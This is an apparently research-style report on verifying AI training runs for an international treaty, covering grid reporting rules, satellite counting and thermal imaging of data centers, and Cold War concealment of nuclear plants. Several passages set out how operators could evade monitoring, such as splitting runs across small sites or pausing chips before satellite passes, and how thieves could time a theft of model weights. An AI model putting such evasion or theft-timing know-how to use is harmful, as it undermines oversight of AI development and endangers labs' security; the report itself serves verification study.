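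Binding rules are on the way. In July the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to file mandatory standards by December 31, 2026, in FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026). Meier (2026), in *NERC Computational Load Update*, a presentation from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, summarizes the August drafts:

- Grid planners must request data that include the expected use or behavior of a site's computing equipment, with updates at least every 13 months.
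- Owners and operators must supply whatever data the grid operator specifies for monitoring in real time.
- Whoever owns a site's main transformer must record disturbances on its high-voltage side and provide the recordings on request.

NERC's draft reliability standards passed their final ballot in October (Walton 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). NERC's standards become enforceable only if FERC approves them.

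The standards as balloted cover computing loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more. At a PUE of 1.2 and 1.4 kW per chip, 50 MW supplies about 30,000 chips. The registration rule NERC was considering in May would have started at 20 MW, or about 12,000 chips. Neither threshold would cover a training run spread over 18 sites of 7 MW each, the kind of evasion Scher and Thiergart expect. The rules are meant to serve the grid, which small sites affect little, so a treaty based on them would need a much lower threshold.

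The use that a data center's operator declares to the utility is only an expectation. The operator could report 60% training and 40% inference, then reverse the shares the following week. A recorder at the transformer is probably more useful to a verifier than the declaration because it measures the actual load.

PJM has also proposed a registry of loads of 50 MW or more, as The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* describes. In Texas, a 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, requires customers with new loads of 75 MW or more to disclose their backup generators and any similar request for power elsewhere in the state, which helps ERCOT weed out duplicate projects. In August 2026, the governor ordered an audit of every data center waiting to connect, according to *How Power Grid Delays Are Reshaping Data Center Deals* (Furman, Zavodnick and Brum, 2026).

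An EU regulation adopted in 2024 requires data centers with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment to report to an EU database once a year. Sites that exclusively serve defense or civil protection are exempt. The others report their total energy use, the share used for computing, their water use and their waste heat. A yearly total can't show when a training run took place, but a rival who saw a site's figures could calculate its average power and PUE. The EU keeps each site's figures confidential and publishes only national and EU-wide totals.

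### Who can read the files

American confidentiality rules protect this data from the public more than from the industry. NERC promises to handle responses to its alert under the confidentiality section of its rules, and it gives FERC only an anonymized summary. But the industry has to share the detailed data for the grid to work. Under the alert, a utility should pass recordings from its sensors to planners, regional coordinators and NERC when they need them to investigate a disturbance. The draft standards also require grid operators to share operating data with other companies that need it. A lab's load profile could therefore end up on the networks of half a dozen organizations that the lab doesn't control.

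A foreign state might get grid data by owning part of a grid company. State Grid Corporation of China holds 40% of the company that runs the Philippines' transmission network, as well as stakes in grid companies in Portugal, Italy and Greece. A minority shareholder doesn't automatically see control-room data, though it may appoint directors or lend engineers who do. Texas has tried to prevent this with a 2021 law that bars companies there from giving firms controlled by China, Iran, North Korea or Russia access to critical infrastructure, including the power grid.

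Hackers don't need a stake in a utility to get its data. In February 2024, CISA and other agencies warned that Volt Typhoon, a group backed by the Chinese state, had broken into the networks of American energy companies and other critical infrastructure. The agencies thought the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis, but an intruder with that access could probably look for customers' load data too. Dominion's sensor archive goes back to the day the data center in Mishra and colleagues' study was connected, so a single theft could reveal a year of patterns in its power use.

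The thief would not need the best data for most of a rival's purposes. If the thief already knows that the site is training a model, billing records can date the end of the run closely enough to time a theft of the weights. Synchronized sensors are most useful for establishing that the site is training.

New monitoring equipment could make this easier. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a design in which a computer at the substation analyzes the waveforms and sends the control center only a summary of any oscillation. This would save a lot of bandwidth and keep most of the raw data at the substation. But if the summary gave the frequency and size of each oscillation, a spy could copy the small file in seconds and learn almost everything that grid data can show about a run's cadence.

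## What satellite images and cooling plant show

Companies keep most of the grid data they collect private, but anyone can buy a satellite image of a data center. States also count satellites among their national technical means, the remote monitoring they use to check compliance with a treaty without entering the other side's territory. Analysts count the cooling equipment in ordinary photographs to estimate how much heat a site could remove. They then check thermal images for warm equipment, which is a sign that the site is using that capacity.

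### Counting fans from above

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how Epoch estimates the capacity of the data centers it tracks. Its researchers first learn of a site from company announcements, news reports, social media posts or other databases. They then check satellite images for cooling units outside the building, rows of backup generators, and a substation, which together distinguish a data center from a warehouse or factory. Knowing what a company's other data centers look like also helps. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched the county for newly cleared land and recognized buildings like those at Amazon's site in Indiana.

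Next, analysts identify the type of cooling. Air-cooled chillers are boxes with many small fans on top, while cooling towers have a few large fans. Confusing the two can make the estimate badly wrong. When Epoch AI treated the cooling units at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin as cooling towers, it estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers.

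The researchers then count the units and measure their fans, which takes images with pixels of 30 cm or less. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI has worked out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its footprint and the number and size of its fans. Two formulas convert that into power:

computing power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

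total site power = computing power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE compares the site's maximum power with that of its computing equipment, whereas ordinary PUE compares average use. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence.

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, for example, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model uses the fans to estimate a combined cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit lists the water flow through the towers as 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's rule of thumb, three gallons a minute correspond to 4,396 watts of cooling, so that flow corresponds to 212 MW, within 1% of the model's estimate.

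The cooling capacity must lie between the computing equipment's peak power and the building's total. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the computing equipment's peak power is therefore between 175 and 210 MW, and the whole building's is between 210 and 253 MW. The actual draw could be well below these peaks, because the image would look the same if half the servers were off.

### How far off the estimates can be

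Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. The Federation of American Scientists points out that an image can show the number of fans but not how fast they turn.

Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. Its estimates were nearly perfect for the two sites whose true cooling capacity it knows. At some other sites, it could compare the model's estimate with one made another way, such as from the number of chips, and the model's estimates were 77% to 118% of those values. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit these reference values, so the model may do worse on unfamiliar sites. Its finding that 80% of estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth is a better guide. An estimate of 100 MW would then usually mean a true capacity of 71 to 140 MW,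 but one in five estimates would be further off.

Other evidence can narrow the range. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six estimates of total power, which ran from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, the Federation of American Scientists inferred that one substation could supply about 150 MW because it was roughly as large as another whose capacity the utility had published. The utility's own figure for the expansion was also 150 MW. Backup generators are becoming less useful for estimating a site's power, because the largest AI sites increasingly install much less backup than they need to run at full power.

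The method does not work on some buildings. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips are packed more tightly, but a state that wanted to hide a site might use one anyway.

The database also leaves out much of the world's AI computing. The 15% coverage mentioned earlier dates from its opening in November 2025, when it held only 13 American sites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Epoch AI estimates that the database covered 45% of the AI computing capacity deployed worldwide as of November 6, 2026 (90% confidence interval 30–78%). A government planning export controls could extrapolate from that sample, but a verifier looking for undeclared sites could not, because sites that someone has tried to hide are the least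 likely to be in it.

### Dating a building is easier than dating a run

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates when each of the site's eight buildings began full operation. Each building adds 103 MW of computing equipment.

| Building | Estimated date | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 26, 2025 | Finished exterior, neatly parked cars, the developer's announcement |
| 2 | December 24, 2025 | Completion date in a state filing |
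| 3 and 4 | May 23, 2026 | Finished exteriors in March, and Oracle's statement in April that 200 MW was running |
| 5 and 6 | September 10, 2026 | Oracle's statement to investors that it had delivered six buildings |
| 7 and 8 | November 1, 2026 | Time that building 3 took from a similar stage |

The images were most useful for ruling dates out. In March, buildings 3 and 4 looked complete but had fewer cars beside them than the first two, which suggested that they were not yet in full use. Most of the dates come from companies and filings, and other sources give different ones. SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research*, a newsletter from a company that sells energy data, gives July 31, 2025 as the start date for each of the first two buildings, nearly five months before Epoch AI's date for building 2. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of "start", since a building can take months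 to go from its first working servers to full operation.

A data center's appearance changes little once it is built, and its chillers look the same from above throughout a training run. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that ordinary satellite images are better for tracking construction than operation, because the main sign of activity at a working site is parked vehicles, which show only that staff are there.

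The construction record puts a ceiling on the computing power a site could have used at a given time. If Epoch AI's dates are right, no training run at Abilene before late May 2026 could have used much more than 206 MW of computing equipment. A verifier could use such a ceiling to reject a claim that a large run took place there earlier, or to show that a state could not yet have broken a limit at that site.

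### What a thermal camera measures

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that surfaces give off, which increases with their temperature. Clark (2026) points out in *This UK Satellite's Thermal Camera Raises Major Privacy Concerns* that such a camera doesn't see through walls. An observer must infer what is happening indoors from the temperature of roofs, chillers and transformers.

Most of a data center's heat leaves as warm air or, at a cooling tower, water vapor, which a thermal camera hardly detects. Suppose a building rejects 100 MW through 20,000 square meters of cooling equipment with surfaces at 40 °C, in surroundings at 25 °C. The warmer surfaces radiate about 97 watts more per square meter than the surroundings, or 1.9 MW in total, which is about 2% of the heat.

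An analyst would have to know the airflow to convert surface temperature to megawatts. If air leaves a chiller 15 °C warmer than it entered, it carries twice as much heat with the fans at full speed as at half speed. Cooling plants adjust their fans to hold the water near a set temperature. When the computing load falls, the fans may slow down while the surfaces stay almost as warm, so two images could look alike even though the building's load had dropped by a third.

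Telling whether a unit is running is much easier. A chiller that has been off for hours is close to the temperature of its surroundings, while a running one is usually several degrees warmer. Cooling towers are harder to judge, because on a hot, dry day evaporation can leave them cooler than the ground nearby.

An analyst could combine thermal images with the counting method to get an upper limit on a site's load. If a building had 100 chillers of 1.5 MW each and only 60 were warm, they could be removing at most 90 MW of heat, subject to error in the estimated capacity per chiller. This would not work if the operator ran all the chillers at partial load instead of switching some off.

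### Free and commercial thermal images

The best-known free thermal images come from the US government's Landsat satellites. Landsat 8's thermal sensor has pixels about 100 meters across, and the satellite passes over each place every 16 days, or every 8 days when combined with Landsat 9. Each pixel covers about a hectare, so it mixes chillers with roofs, parking lots and grass. If chillers 15 °C warmer than everything else fill a tenth of a pixel, its average temperature rises by only about 1.5 °C, and sunlight on a dark roof can easily raise it by more.

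In a poster for HAQAST, a NASA-supported program, Daniel Friedland and Tracey Holloway of the University of Wisconsin-Madison used Landsat 8 satellite images to examine a data center in Atlanta. The images, from January to June 2022, showed that the building was visibly warmer than its surroundings. The poster does not compare the building's temperature with the site's power use or with the temperature of a warehouse that has a similar roof, so it is weak evidence about computing. The researchers plan to study how the heat of several data centers changes over time.

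Commercial images are sharper than Landsat's. Hydrosat (2026) advertises 30-meter pixels and a temperature error below 2 °C. The British company SatVu offers 3.5-meter pixels, about 800 of which fit into one Landsat pixel. Its chief executive, Anthony Baker, compared the two in The National's *Heat-tracking satellite can see inside conflict zone buildings* (2026): "We can see a vehicle, they can see a building." At that resolution, an analyst can distinguish a row of chillers from the roof beside it, though one of Omaha's 5.5-meter fans would span fewer than two pixels.

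### SatVu's evidence

SatVu's first published image of a data center shows a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. According to SatVu (2025), heat from the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards shows which parts of the site are active. The company gives no figure in megawatts. It describes the image as showing activity in near real time, but Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that the image came from SatVu's first satellite, HotSat-1. That satellite stopped working in December 2023, according to ESA's *About HotSat-1*, two years before SatVu released the image.

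SatVu launched its replacement, HotSat-2, on March 30, 2026. The images it has published since are mostly of energy sites:

- SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) includes a Cuban refinery that the satellite photographed on April 25, two days before the government announced the refinery's first products from domestic crude. The announcement gives some independent support for the claim that the refinery was running.
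- The same release says that an Australian gas plant was running at 50% of capacity, but does not explain how SatVu arrived at the figure.
- SatVu's *Hot or Not* (2026) describes a plant for liquefying gas in Texas. One of its production lines gave off no detectable heat on May 3. On July 9, the line's turbine exhausts and long rows of air-cooled heat exchangers were warm.

The Texas plant is the closest parallel to a data center, because many data centers also use rows of air-cooled equipment. The case supports the view that HotSat-2 can detect when such equipment is on. But AllSource Analysis, a business partner of SatVu, did the analysis and also used other data and a plan of the plant. The two images were taken 67 days apart, so on their own they date the start-up only to within about two months.

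HotSat-2 has photographed at least one AI site, a data center in Abilene. UP42's *SatVu*, a catalog page from a marketplace for satellite images, shows the image but includes no analysis of the data center's load.

SatVu makes stronger claims in its marketing. Its *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) tells investors that the heat from chillers and substations changes with the workload, and that the company can detect a site's opening days or weeks before an announcement. The second claim is plausible because it requires only detecting whether a site is running. To test the first, a data-center operator could give SatVu's analysts images taken at 20 different loads and in different weather, without the power readings, and then compare their load estimates with those readings.

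### Delay, cloud and infrequent passes

The heat visible in a satellite image also responds slowly to changes in the chips' power, because a cooling loop holds a lot of water. If the 1,000-cubic-meter loop from the earlier example carries 100 MW from the chips, runs 15 °C above the outside air and has fans at a constant speed, it takes about 10 minutes to complete two-thirds of its response to a change in load, and half an hour to complete 95%. The next table shows the effect of different events, assuming that idle chips still draw a quarter of their normal power.

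| Event | Fall in chip power | Fall in water temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Dip in one iteration (0.3 seconds) | 30 MW | 0.002 °C |
| Checkpoint (20 seconds) | 75 MW | 0.4 °C |
| Crash (18 minutes) | 75 MW | 9 °C |
| End of run, chips left idle | 75 MW | 11 °C |

No thermal image could show the iteration cadence, and the effect of a checkpoint would be indistinguishable from those of ordinary changes in wind and sunlight. A crash would be visible only if the satellite was overhead at the time. With one image a day, the chance of catching a particular 18-minute crash is about 1 in 80. Payload reports that SatVu eventually wants to offer 20 images a day, which would raise the chance to about 1 in 4.

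Cloud makes the gaps between usable images longer, because infrared radiation at these wavelengths does not pass through thick cloud. SatVu nevertheless tells investors that its monitoring works regardless of weather. Under UP42's terms, customers who place a standard order must accept at least 25% cloud cover, and a high-priority image may show nothing but cloud.

Thermal images could still show roughly when a training run ended. If HotSat-2 took an image every day and half were cloudy, an observer would usually get a clear view every two or three days, which is often enough to time a theft of the weights. With Landsat 8 alone, clear views would be about a month apart on average. In either case, the observer could tell that the run had ended only if the site cooled down. If the lab filled the free chips with inference, the chillers would stay as warm as before.

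The satellite's schedule might help with that problem. *HOTSAT-2*, an entry in the World Meteorological Organization's satellite database, lists an equator crossing at noon local time, so the satellite also crosses on the night side around midnight. Demand for inference fell at night in the simulation by Vercellino and colleagues, while a training run draws about the same power at noon and midnight. A site that was consistently less active at midnight would probably be serving nearby customers. The comparison would be difficult, however, because the noon sun warms the equipment and a company can serve customers in many time zones. Steady activity could also come from batch inference.

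A predictable orbit also helps an operator who wants chillers to look inactive, because the operator could pause the chips half an hour before each noon and midnight pass. The pauses would take up about an hour a day, or 4% of computing time, and could make a site that had promised to shut down appear to have done so. With more satellites overhead, the operator would lose more computing time. The National reports that SatVu plans eight satellites. SatLeo Labs, an Indian company, plans 15 by early 2030 and says they will cover all land at least twice a day, according to Space.com's *India's SatLeo Labs wants to build a 'thermometer for Earth' in space*.

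### Fans, plumes, water and drones

Someone near the site could watch the cooling equipment for longer than a satellite can. Moving fans show that the plant is running, and a video could show how fast they turn. Fan speed depends on the weather as well as the load, so an observer would have to compare days with similar temperatures. A sudden drop in speed on a hot afternoon would be good evidence that the load had fallen, but it wouldn't show which job had stopped.

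Vapor plumes are less informative. They form when warm, moist air from a cooling tower meets cooler air and some of the vapor condenses. A lightly loaded tower can produce a large plume on a cold, damp morning, and a fully loaded one may produce none on a hot, dry day. A plume therefore confirms that a tower is running, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it is off.

Water use is a better measure of how much heat a site removes. Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.4 million joules, so if the Omaha towers ran at full capacity and all the heat left by evaporation, they would use about 7,500 cubic meters a day. Some heat leaves as warm air instead, and operators also drain some water to stop minerals from building up. An analyst who allowed for both could use a water company's daily records to tell when a long run began or ended, if the site was otherwise lightly used.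 Monthly bills would be too coarse to time a theft. Water records wouldn't help at a site like Abilene, where the developer, Crusoe, says the cooling system recirculates its water and consumes none to remove heat.

Drones can carry thermal cameras close enough to inspect single units. SynMax flew one over Abilene and found that all the heat exchangers on the first two buildings were warm. The images show that the cooling system was removing heat, which could have come from AI workloads or from hardware tests. SynMax calls them definitive evidence of live AI workloads, although it expects the first heat from buildings 3 and 4 to come from testing. It also says that cold heat exchangers mean the chips are idle or offline, but idle chips that are still switched on would leave the exchangers somewhat warm.

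A drone flight gives only a short record, but a thermal camera on neighboring land could take an image every minute for weeks. These images might help distinguish training from inference, because training is interrupted often, and each interruption that took more than a few minutes to repair would cool all of a building's heat exchangers at once. A company could test this by filming one of its own buildings and comparing the temperature drops with its record of crashes.

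## What nuclear production plants could hide of their electricity and heat

During the Second World War and the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union tried to hide the plants that made uranium and plutonium for nuclear weapons. The largest plants used about as much electricity as the biggest AI data centers do now. They ran day and night, and nearly all the energy they used left as heat. Declassified records and later satellite studies let us check what outsiders could learn about them.

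### Why the plants needed so much power and water

Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that a bomb needs. The rest is almost entirely uranium-238, which is slightly heavier but behaves almost identically in chemical reactions, so plants have to separate the two by weight. In gaseous diffusion, pumps force a uranium gas through porous barriers, and slightly more of the lighter form gets through. Each barrier separates very little, so a plant has hundreds or thousands of stages and pumps most of the gas through them again and again. The gaseous diffusion chapter of Henry Smyth's official history of the American bomb project estimates that the first stage may have to handle 100,000 times the volume of gas that comes out as product.

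Zhang and von Hippel (2000), in *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors and Gaseous-Diffusion Plants*, give figures that convert this pumping into electricity. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU). A kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes about 208 SWU, and a diffusion plant uses 2.3 to 3 megawatt-hours for each one. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kg as enough for a weapon, which gives:

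25 kg × 208 SWU per kg × 2.5 MWh per SWU = 13,000 MWh

Spread over a year, that is a steady load of about 1.5 MW. Plants that supplied whole arsenals were hundreds of times larger.

Plutonium production has the opposite problem because it releases energy. A reactor turns uranium-238 into plutonium while splitting uranium-235, which produces a great deal of heat. Smyth's report estimates that making a kilogram of plutonium a day would take a plant of 500 to 1,500 MW. The first American production reactors, at Hanford in Washington State, used water from the Columbia River to carry the heat away. By Zhang and von Hippel's figures, removing 1,000 MW of heat takes 16 cubic meters of water a second if the water warms by 15 °C. According to the Department of Energy (2013), the water-treatment system for each of Hanford's three wartime reactors was comparable to that of a large city.

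### Wartime secrecy

Hanford's planners couldn't hide its electricity demand from the supplier. According to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a federal agency asked the Bonneville Power Administration, which sold power from dams on the Columbia, to supply a "mystery load" at the site in January 1943. In *Power system development for service to Hanford plutonium plant*, Bonneville engineers Hoard and Curtin (1946) recalled a warning that the load was one of the war's top secrets and wrote that nobody seemed to know what the plant would make.

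Other industries gave the load some cover. The agency that made the request was also setting up metal and chemical plants in the region to use power from the same dams. In Tennessee, the uranium separation plants at Oak Ridge bought electricity from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), whose other critical wartime customer was the aluminum maker Alcoa. Aluminum smelters also use a lot of power around the clock, so someone who noticed a huge new load had no particular reason to suspect a bomb project.

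The worst known leak about Hanford's power came from Homer Angell, a congressman from Oregon. In April 1944 he publicly defended the project's funding by saying that the unexplained load was for "a new weapon of warfare" that would turn large amounts of electricity into a projectile. The Office of Censorship tried and failed to stop Portland's *Oregon Journal* from reporting his remarks. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council says the secret still held, which is plausible because Angell named neither uranium nor plutonium. But a foreign physicist who read the story could have guessed a good deal.

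More than 51,000 people worked at Hanford between 1943 and 1945, and fewer than 500 knew what they were making, according to the Washington Secretary of State's *Archives Spotlight*. The Soviet Union learned about the bomb from people who did know, such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs, so it had little need to study electricity supplies.

### The claim that Oak Ridge used a seventh of US electricity

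Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer who ran the project's Manhattan District, wrote in 1987 that Oak Ridge had used a seventh of all the electricity generated in the United States. An official history, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, repeats the claim. If it were true, Oak Ridge's electricity use would have been visible even in national statistics.

Reed showed from official records in *Kilowatts to Kilotons* that the claim that Oak Ridge used a seventh of US electricity was too high by a factor of about 16. In August 1945, the peak month, Oak Ridge used about 200 million kilowatt-hours, an average of 269 MW. That was 0.9% of the roughly 22,700 million kilowatt-hours the country generated in a typical month. A seventh would have been nearly 4,400 MW, more than TVA's entire capacity of 2,507 MW.

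Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of Oak Ridge's share of TVA's capacity. The site's full supply of 310 MW was about 12% of that capacity, or an eighth. Reed assumes that all this power came from TVA, although the diffusion plant also had its own power station, which the K-25 History Center's *Power House Area / S-50* rates at 238 MW. Even if the August figure left out that station's output and the station ran at full power all month, Oak Ridge's share of national generation would have been only 1.7%.

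A spy would therefore have learned much more from TVA's records than from national ones. The site's largest user of electricity was Y-12, which separated uranium with powerful magnets. Reed's graph of Y-12's monthly consumption shows that the plant shut down promptly when the war ended, so anyone with TVA's records could have seen the change within a month or two.

### Reconstructing the Urals grid from a photograph

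In the 1950s the CIA had the reverse problem of estimating, without access to any records, how much power Soviet atomic plants used. A plant's output is proportional to its power use, so the estimate mattered for counting Soviet bombs. Lowenhaupt's 1967 article *The Decryption of a Picture*, in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes how his colleague Charles Reeves made such an estimate for the Urals.

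Reeves had previously controlled the flow of electricity around Boston. In August 1958 he noticed a photograph in the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk* of the control room in Sverdlovsk that managed the Urals grid. On the wall was a diagram in which panels represented power stations and substations, and lines represented the connections between them. Censors had covered the names and meters and cropped the picture, but they had left the layout visible. Reeves worked it out roughly as follows:

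1. He found a landmark. The lines leaving one long panel matched a trade journal's diagram of the Kama hydroelectric station, whose 24 small generators also explained the panel's length.
2. He followed the lines. Soviet publications described high-voltage lines from Kama to a substation near Sverdlovsk, and another from there towards Chelyabinsk. Tracing them on the wall identified four more panels.
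3. He tested his reading of the symbols. If certain dots stood for generators, two of the power stations had eight and five. British engineers who visited both in 1957 had reported the same numbers.
4. He looked for substations that were too large for the towns around them. Three of these fitted the atomic sites at Kyshtym, Verkh Neyvinsk and Nizhnyaya Tura.
5. He checked distances. A Soviet book described a line from Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles long. Measured along the railroad, 102 miles reached only to Verkh Neyvinsk, where the CIA believed there was a diffusion plant.
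6. He calculated the flow of power from the lines entering each site and the power stations that fed them. Verkh Neyvinsk had ten lines, three of them at the higher of the grid's two main voltages.

He also used more than 100 Soviet articles, reports from returned prisoners of war, and pictures from camera balloons that had drifted over the region. One balloon picture showed that the lines from the power station at Nizhnyaya Tura bypassed the industrial city of Nizhniy Tagil, so the station seemed to exist only to supply the atomic sites.

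In April 1959, eight months after finding the photograph, Reeves estimated the power supply to Verkh Neyvinsk at 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15%. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the site that July, and analysts concluded from its pictures that the estimate was about 10% too high, which puts the true figure near 910 MW. The pictures also showed that some of the dots on the diagram stood for switches rather than transformers, so Reeves had been right not to estimate the power from the dots.

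This impressive result is a single success described by a colleague, and the U-2 figure was also an estimate. Clouds hid Kyshtym from the U-2, so it couldn't confirm Reeves's estimate of 150 MW (±30%) for the plutonium reactors there. For Nizhnyaya Tura, he estimated up to 100 MW and correctly worked out how the substations were arranged, but he couldn't tell from either what the site did. The U-2 pictures showed that it made and stored nuclear weapons.

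The CIA could do this partly because Verkh Neyvinsk used so much of its region's electricity. The CIA's 1961 report *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* put the region's generating capacity at about 6,500 MW, so the plant needed roughly a seventh of it.

### What Soviet planners did to hide the plants

In November 1945 Igor Kurchatov, scientific director of the Soviet atomic project, wrote to its chief, Lavrenti Beria, about where to build the first plutonium plant. In the letter, which Bukharin quotes in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, Kurchatov warned that cooling towers would give off a lot of steam, especially in winter, and reveal the site. He wanted the plant beside Lake Kyzyltash, which could cool it without towers. Others objected that enemy pilots could use the lake as a landmark, but he replied that the area had many similar lakes. The Soviets built the plant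 at Lake Kyzyltash.

The choice eliminated the steam, but the reactors still warmed the lake. Zhang and von Hippel describe thermal satellite images in which part of the lake was up to 10 °C warmer than the rest in 1987 and up to 15 °C warmer in 1993. All five plutonium reactors had reportedly shut down by the end of 1990, so the warm water in 1993 probably came from reactors that made tritium, another bomb material. The images showed that reactors were running, but not which material they were making.

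The Soviet Union also protected its plants by building them in ten closed cities that appeared on no public map, banning flights over them and censoring the residents' letters. Tens of thousands of prisoners helped with the construction, and the authorities sent them to remote camps afterwards to keep them from talking. At the plutonium plant, only the director knew the production plans.

None of this hid the sites. Bukharin reports that by 1965 the United States had correctly identified every Soviet center that produced uranium or plutonium for weapons. Smaller factories without distinctive signatures, such as those making non-nuclear parts for warheads, may have escaped notice.

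American analysts also had reasonably accurate figures for the power entering the diffusion plants, but they were very unsure how much enriched uranium came out because they didn't know how efficiently the plants used the power. A verifier who tries to estimate the number of arithmetic operations a data center performs from its power use has the same difficulty.

### Detecting reactors and diffusion plants from space

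Zhang and von Hippel studied several kinds of plant to see whether anyone with commercial satellite images could confirm that a country had stopped making bomb material. The heat figures for the two centrifuge plants in the table follow from their capacities and energy use.

| Site | Electricity or heat | Size | What the images showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reactors at Savannah River, US | More than 2,500 MW each | Hot water flowed into swamps | Streams about 4 km long, at least 5 °C warmer than the river (from an aircraft) |
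| Portsmouth diffusion plant, US | Typically 1,000 MW | Three buildings of 11–13 hectares | Warm roofs and vapor plumes |
| Lanzhou diffusion plant, China | 86 MW at full capacity | 600 × 60 m | No detectable heat in 1989 |
| Almelo centrifuge plant, Netherlands | 2–7 MW | 120 × 120 m | No convincing signal in 1992 |
| Kahuta centrifuge plant, Pakistan | 0.1–0.5 MW | 650–1,100 m² | Too small for the satellites of 2000 |

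Diffusion plants have warm roofs because operators keep the uranium gas hot, typically above 70 °C, to stop it from turning solid. At Portsmouth, vents in the roof let out the hot air. Bernstein (2001), in *Monitoring large enrichment plants using thermal imagery from commercial satellites*, studied archived images of Portsmouth from the Landsat-5 satellite, with thermal pixels 120 meters across. The roofs stood out clearly in an image from March 1994. They were fainter in one from February 1991, perhaps because of a brisk wind, but plumes from the cooling towers showed that the plant was running.

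A missing signal is harder to interpret. The Lanzhou building was only half as wide as a Landsat-5 pixel, so the lack of a signal in the 1989 image could mean that the plant had stopped or that the satellite couldn't detect its operation. A much sharper ordinary photograph from February 2000 was more useful. It showed vapor at a nearby coal-fired power station but none above the plant's cooling towers, so the weather can't explain the difference.

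Analysts still use vapor to judge whether a plant is running. Kobayashi (2026), in *Satellite Image Analysis*, reports periodic steam since January 2026 beside a new plant in China's Gansu Province that will extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, and concludes that the plant has probably begun operating. How much plutonium it has extracted cannot be determined from the steam.

An operator can hide some of this heat. Zhang and von Hippel suggest releasing the warm water deep in a large river, through a long pipe with many holes. The best civilian satellite of the time could detect temperature differences as small as 0.2 °C. They calculate that diluting the heat of a 1,000 MW reactor to that level takes about 1,200 cubic meters of water a second. The Soviet Union had three reactors inside a mountain near Krasnoyarsk, with a combined heat output of up to 6,000 MW. With perfect mixing, the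 Yenisei River might have diluted even that much heat enough to hide it. A 30 MW reactor, which could make enough plutonium for about one bomb a year, would need only 36 cubic meters a second, and many rivers carry more.

By the same calculation, a 100 MW data center would need a river flow of 120 cubic meters a second to hide its heat. A state could therefore hide the heat in a moderately large river, but the building and its power supply would still be visible.

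Cooling towers are harder to disguise. An operator could mix dry air into the vapor to make the plume disappear, but this would greatly reduce the cooling in most climates. Because plumes are faint in dry air, Zhang and von Hippel expected a shutdown of Israel's desert reactor at Dimona to be hard to confirm. In a companion report on diffusion plants, they say satellites can show whether a large plant is operating, but only "in the absence of significant concealment efforts".

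### How centrifuges removed the signature

A centrifuge separates uranium by spinning it very fast as a gas, which pushes the heavier isotope towards the wall. This takes 100 to 300 kilowatt-hours per SWU, about a tenth of what diffusion needs. A centrifuge plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year therefore draws an average of 60 to 180 kilowatts, compared with 1.5 megawatts for a diffusion plant.

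The heat is also much less concentrated. Zhang and von Hippel calculate that the Almelo plant gave off 150 to 460 watts per square meter of floor, compared with about 70 for an ordinary American office building and 2,600 for Portsmouth. At Kahuta, the centrifuges would have filled less than a tenth of a Landsat-5 pixel, though a plant of that size could produce enough uranium for two or three bombs a year. A roof 5 °C warmer than its surroundings would raise that pixel's average temperature by less than 0.4 °C, too little for the satellite to detect, since its limit was 0.5 to 1 °C at best.

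The Soviet Union made this change at Verkh Neyvinsk, the site whose power supply Reeves had estimated. According to Bukharin, a pilot centrifuge plant began operating there in 1957, the year before *Ogonëk* published the photograph, and a full industrial plant was running by 1964. US analysts had a good figure for the site's power but were wrong about how it was being used. An intelligence estimate that year judged significant production by centrifuges unlikely, partly because the diffusion plants were so large.

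Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on centrifuges in the Soviet Union, patented a design in the West after returning home. Soviet officials considered the design their invention but decided not to object, because a complaint would have revealed their interest in centrifuges.

### What carries over to data centers

The largest AI sites are as conspicuous as diffusion plants were. The computers at Amazon's New Carlisle site can draw slightly more power than Reeves estimated for all of Verkh Neyvinsk. A state that couldn't hide such a plant in a closed city is unlikely to hide a data center of the same size. Such a load would be somewhat easier to hide on a modern grid. A load of 1,000 MW was about a seventh of the Urals' capacity, but it would have been only 1% of the demand PJM was serving in July 2026.

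Identifying the activity is harder. Reeves could treat a large substation far from any city as a likely atomic plant, because few other users in remote parts of the Urals needed so much power. Today a substation like that could easily serve an ordinary commercial data center, and a secret training run could take place in a building the operator has declared.

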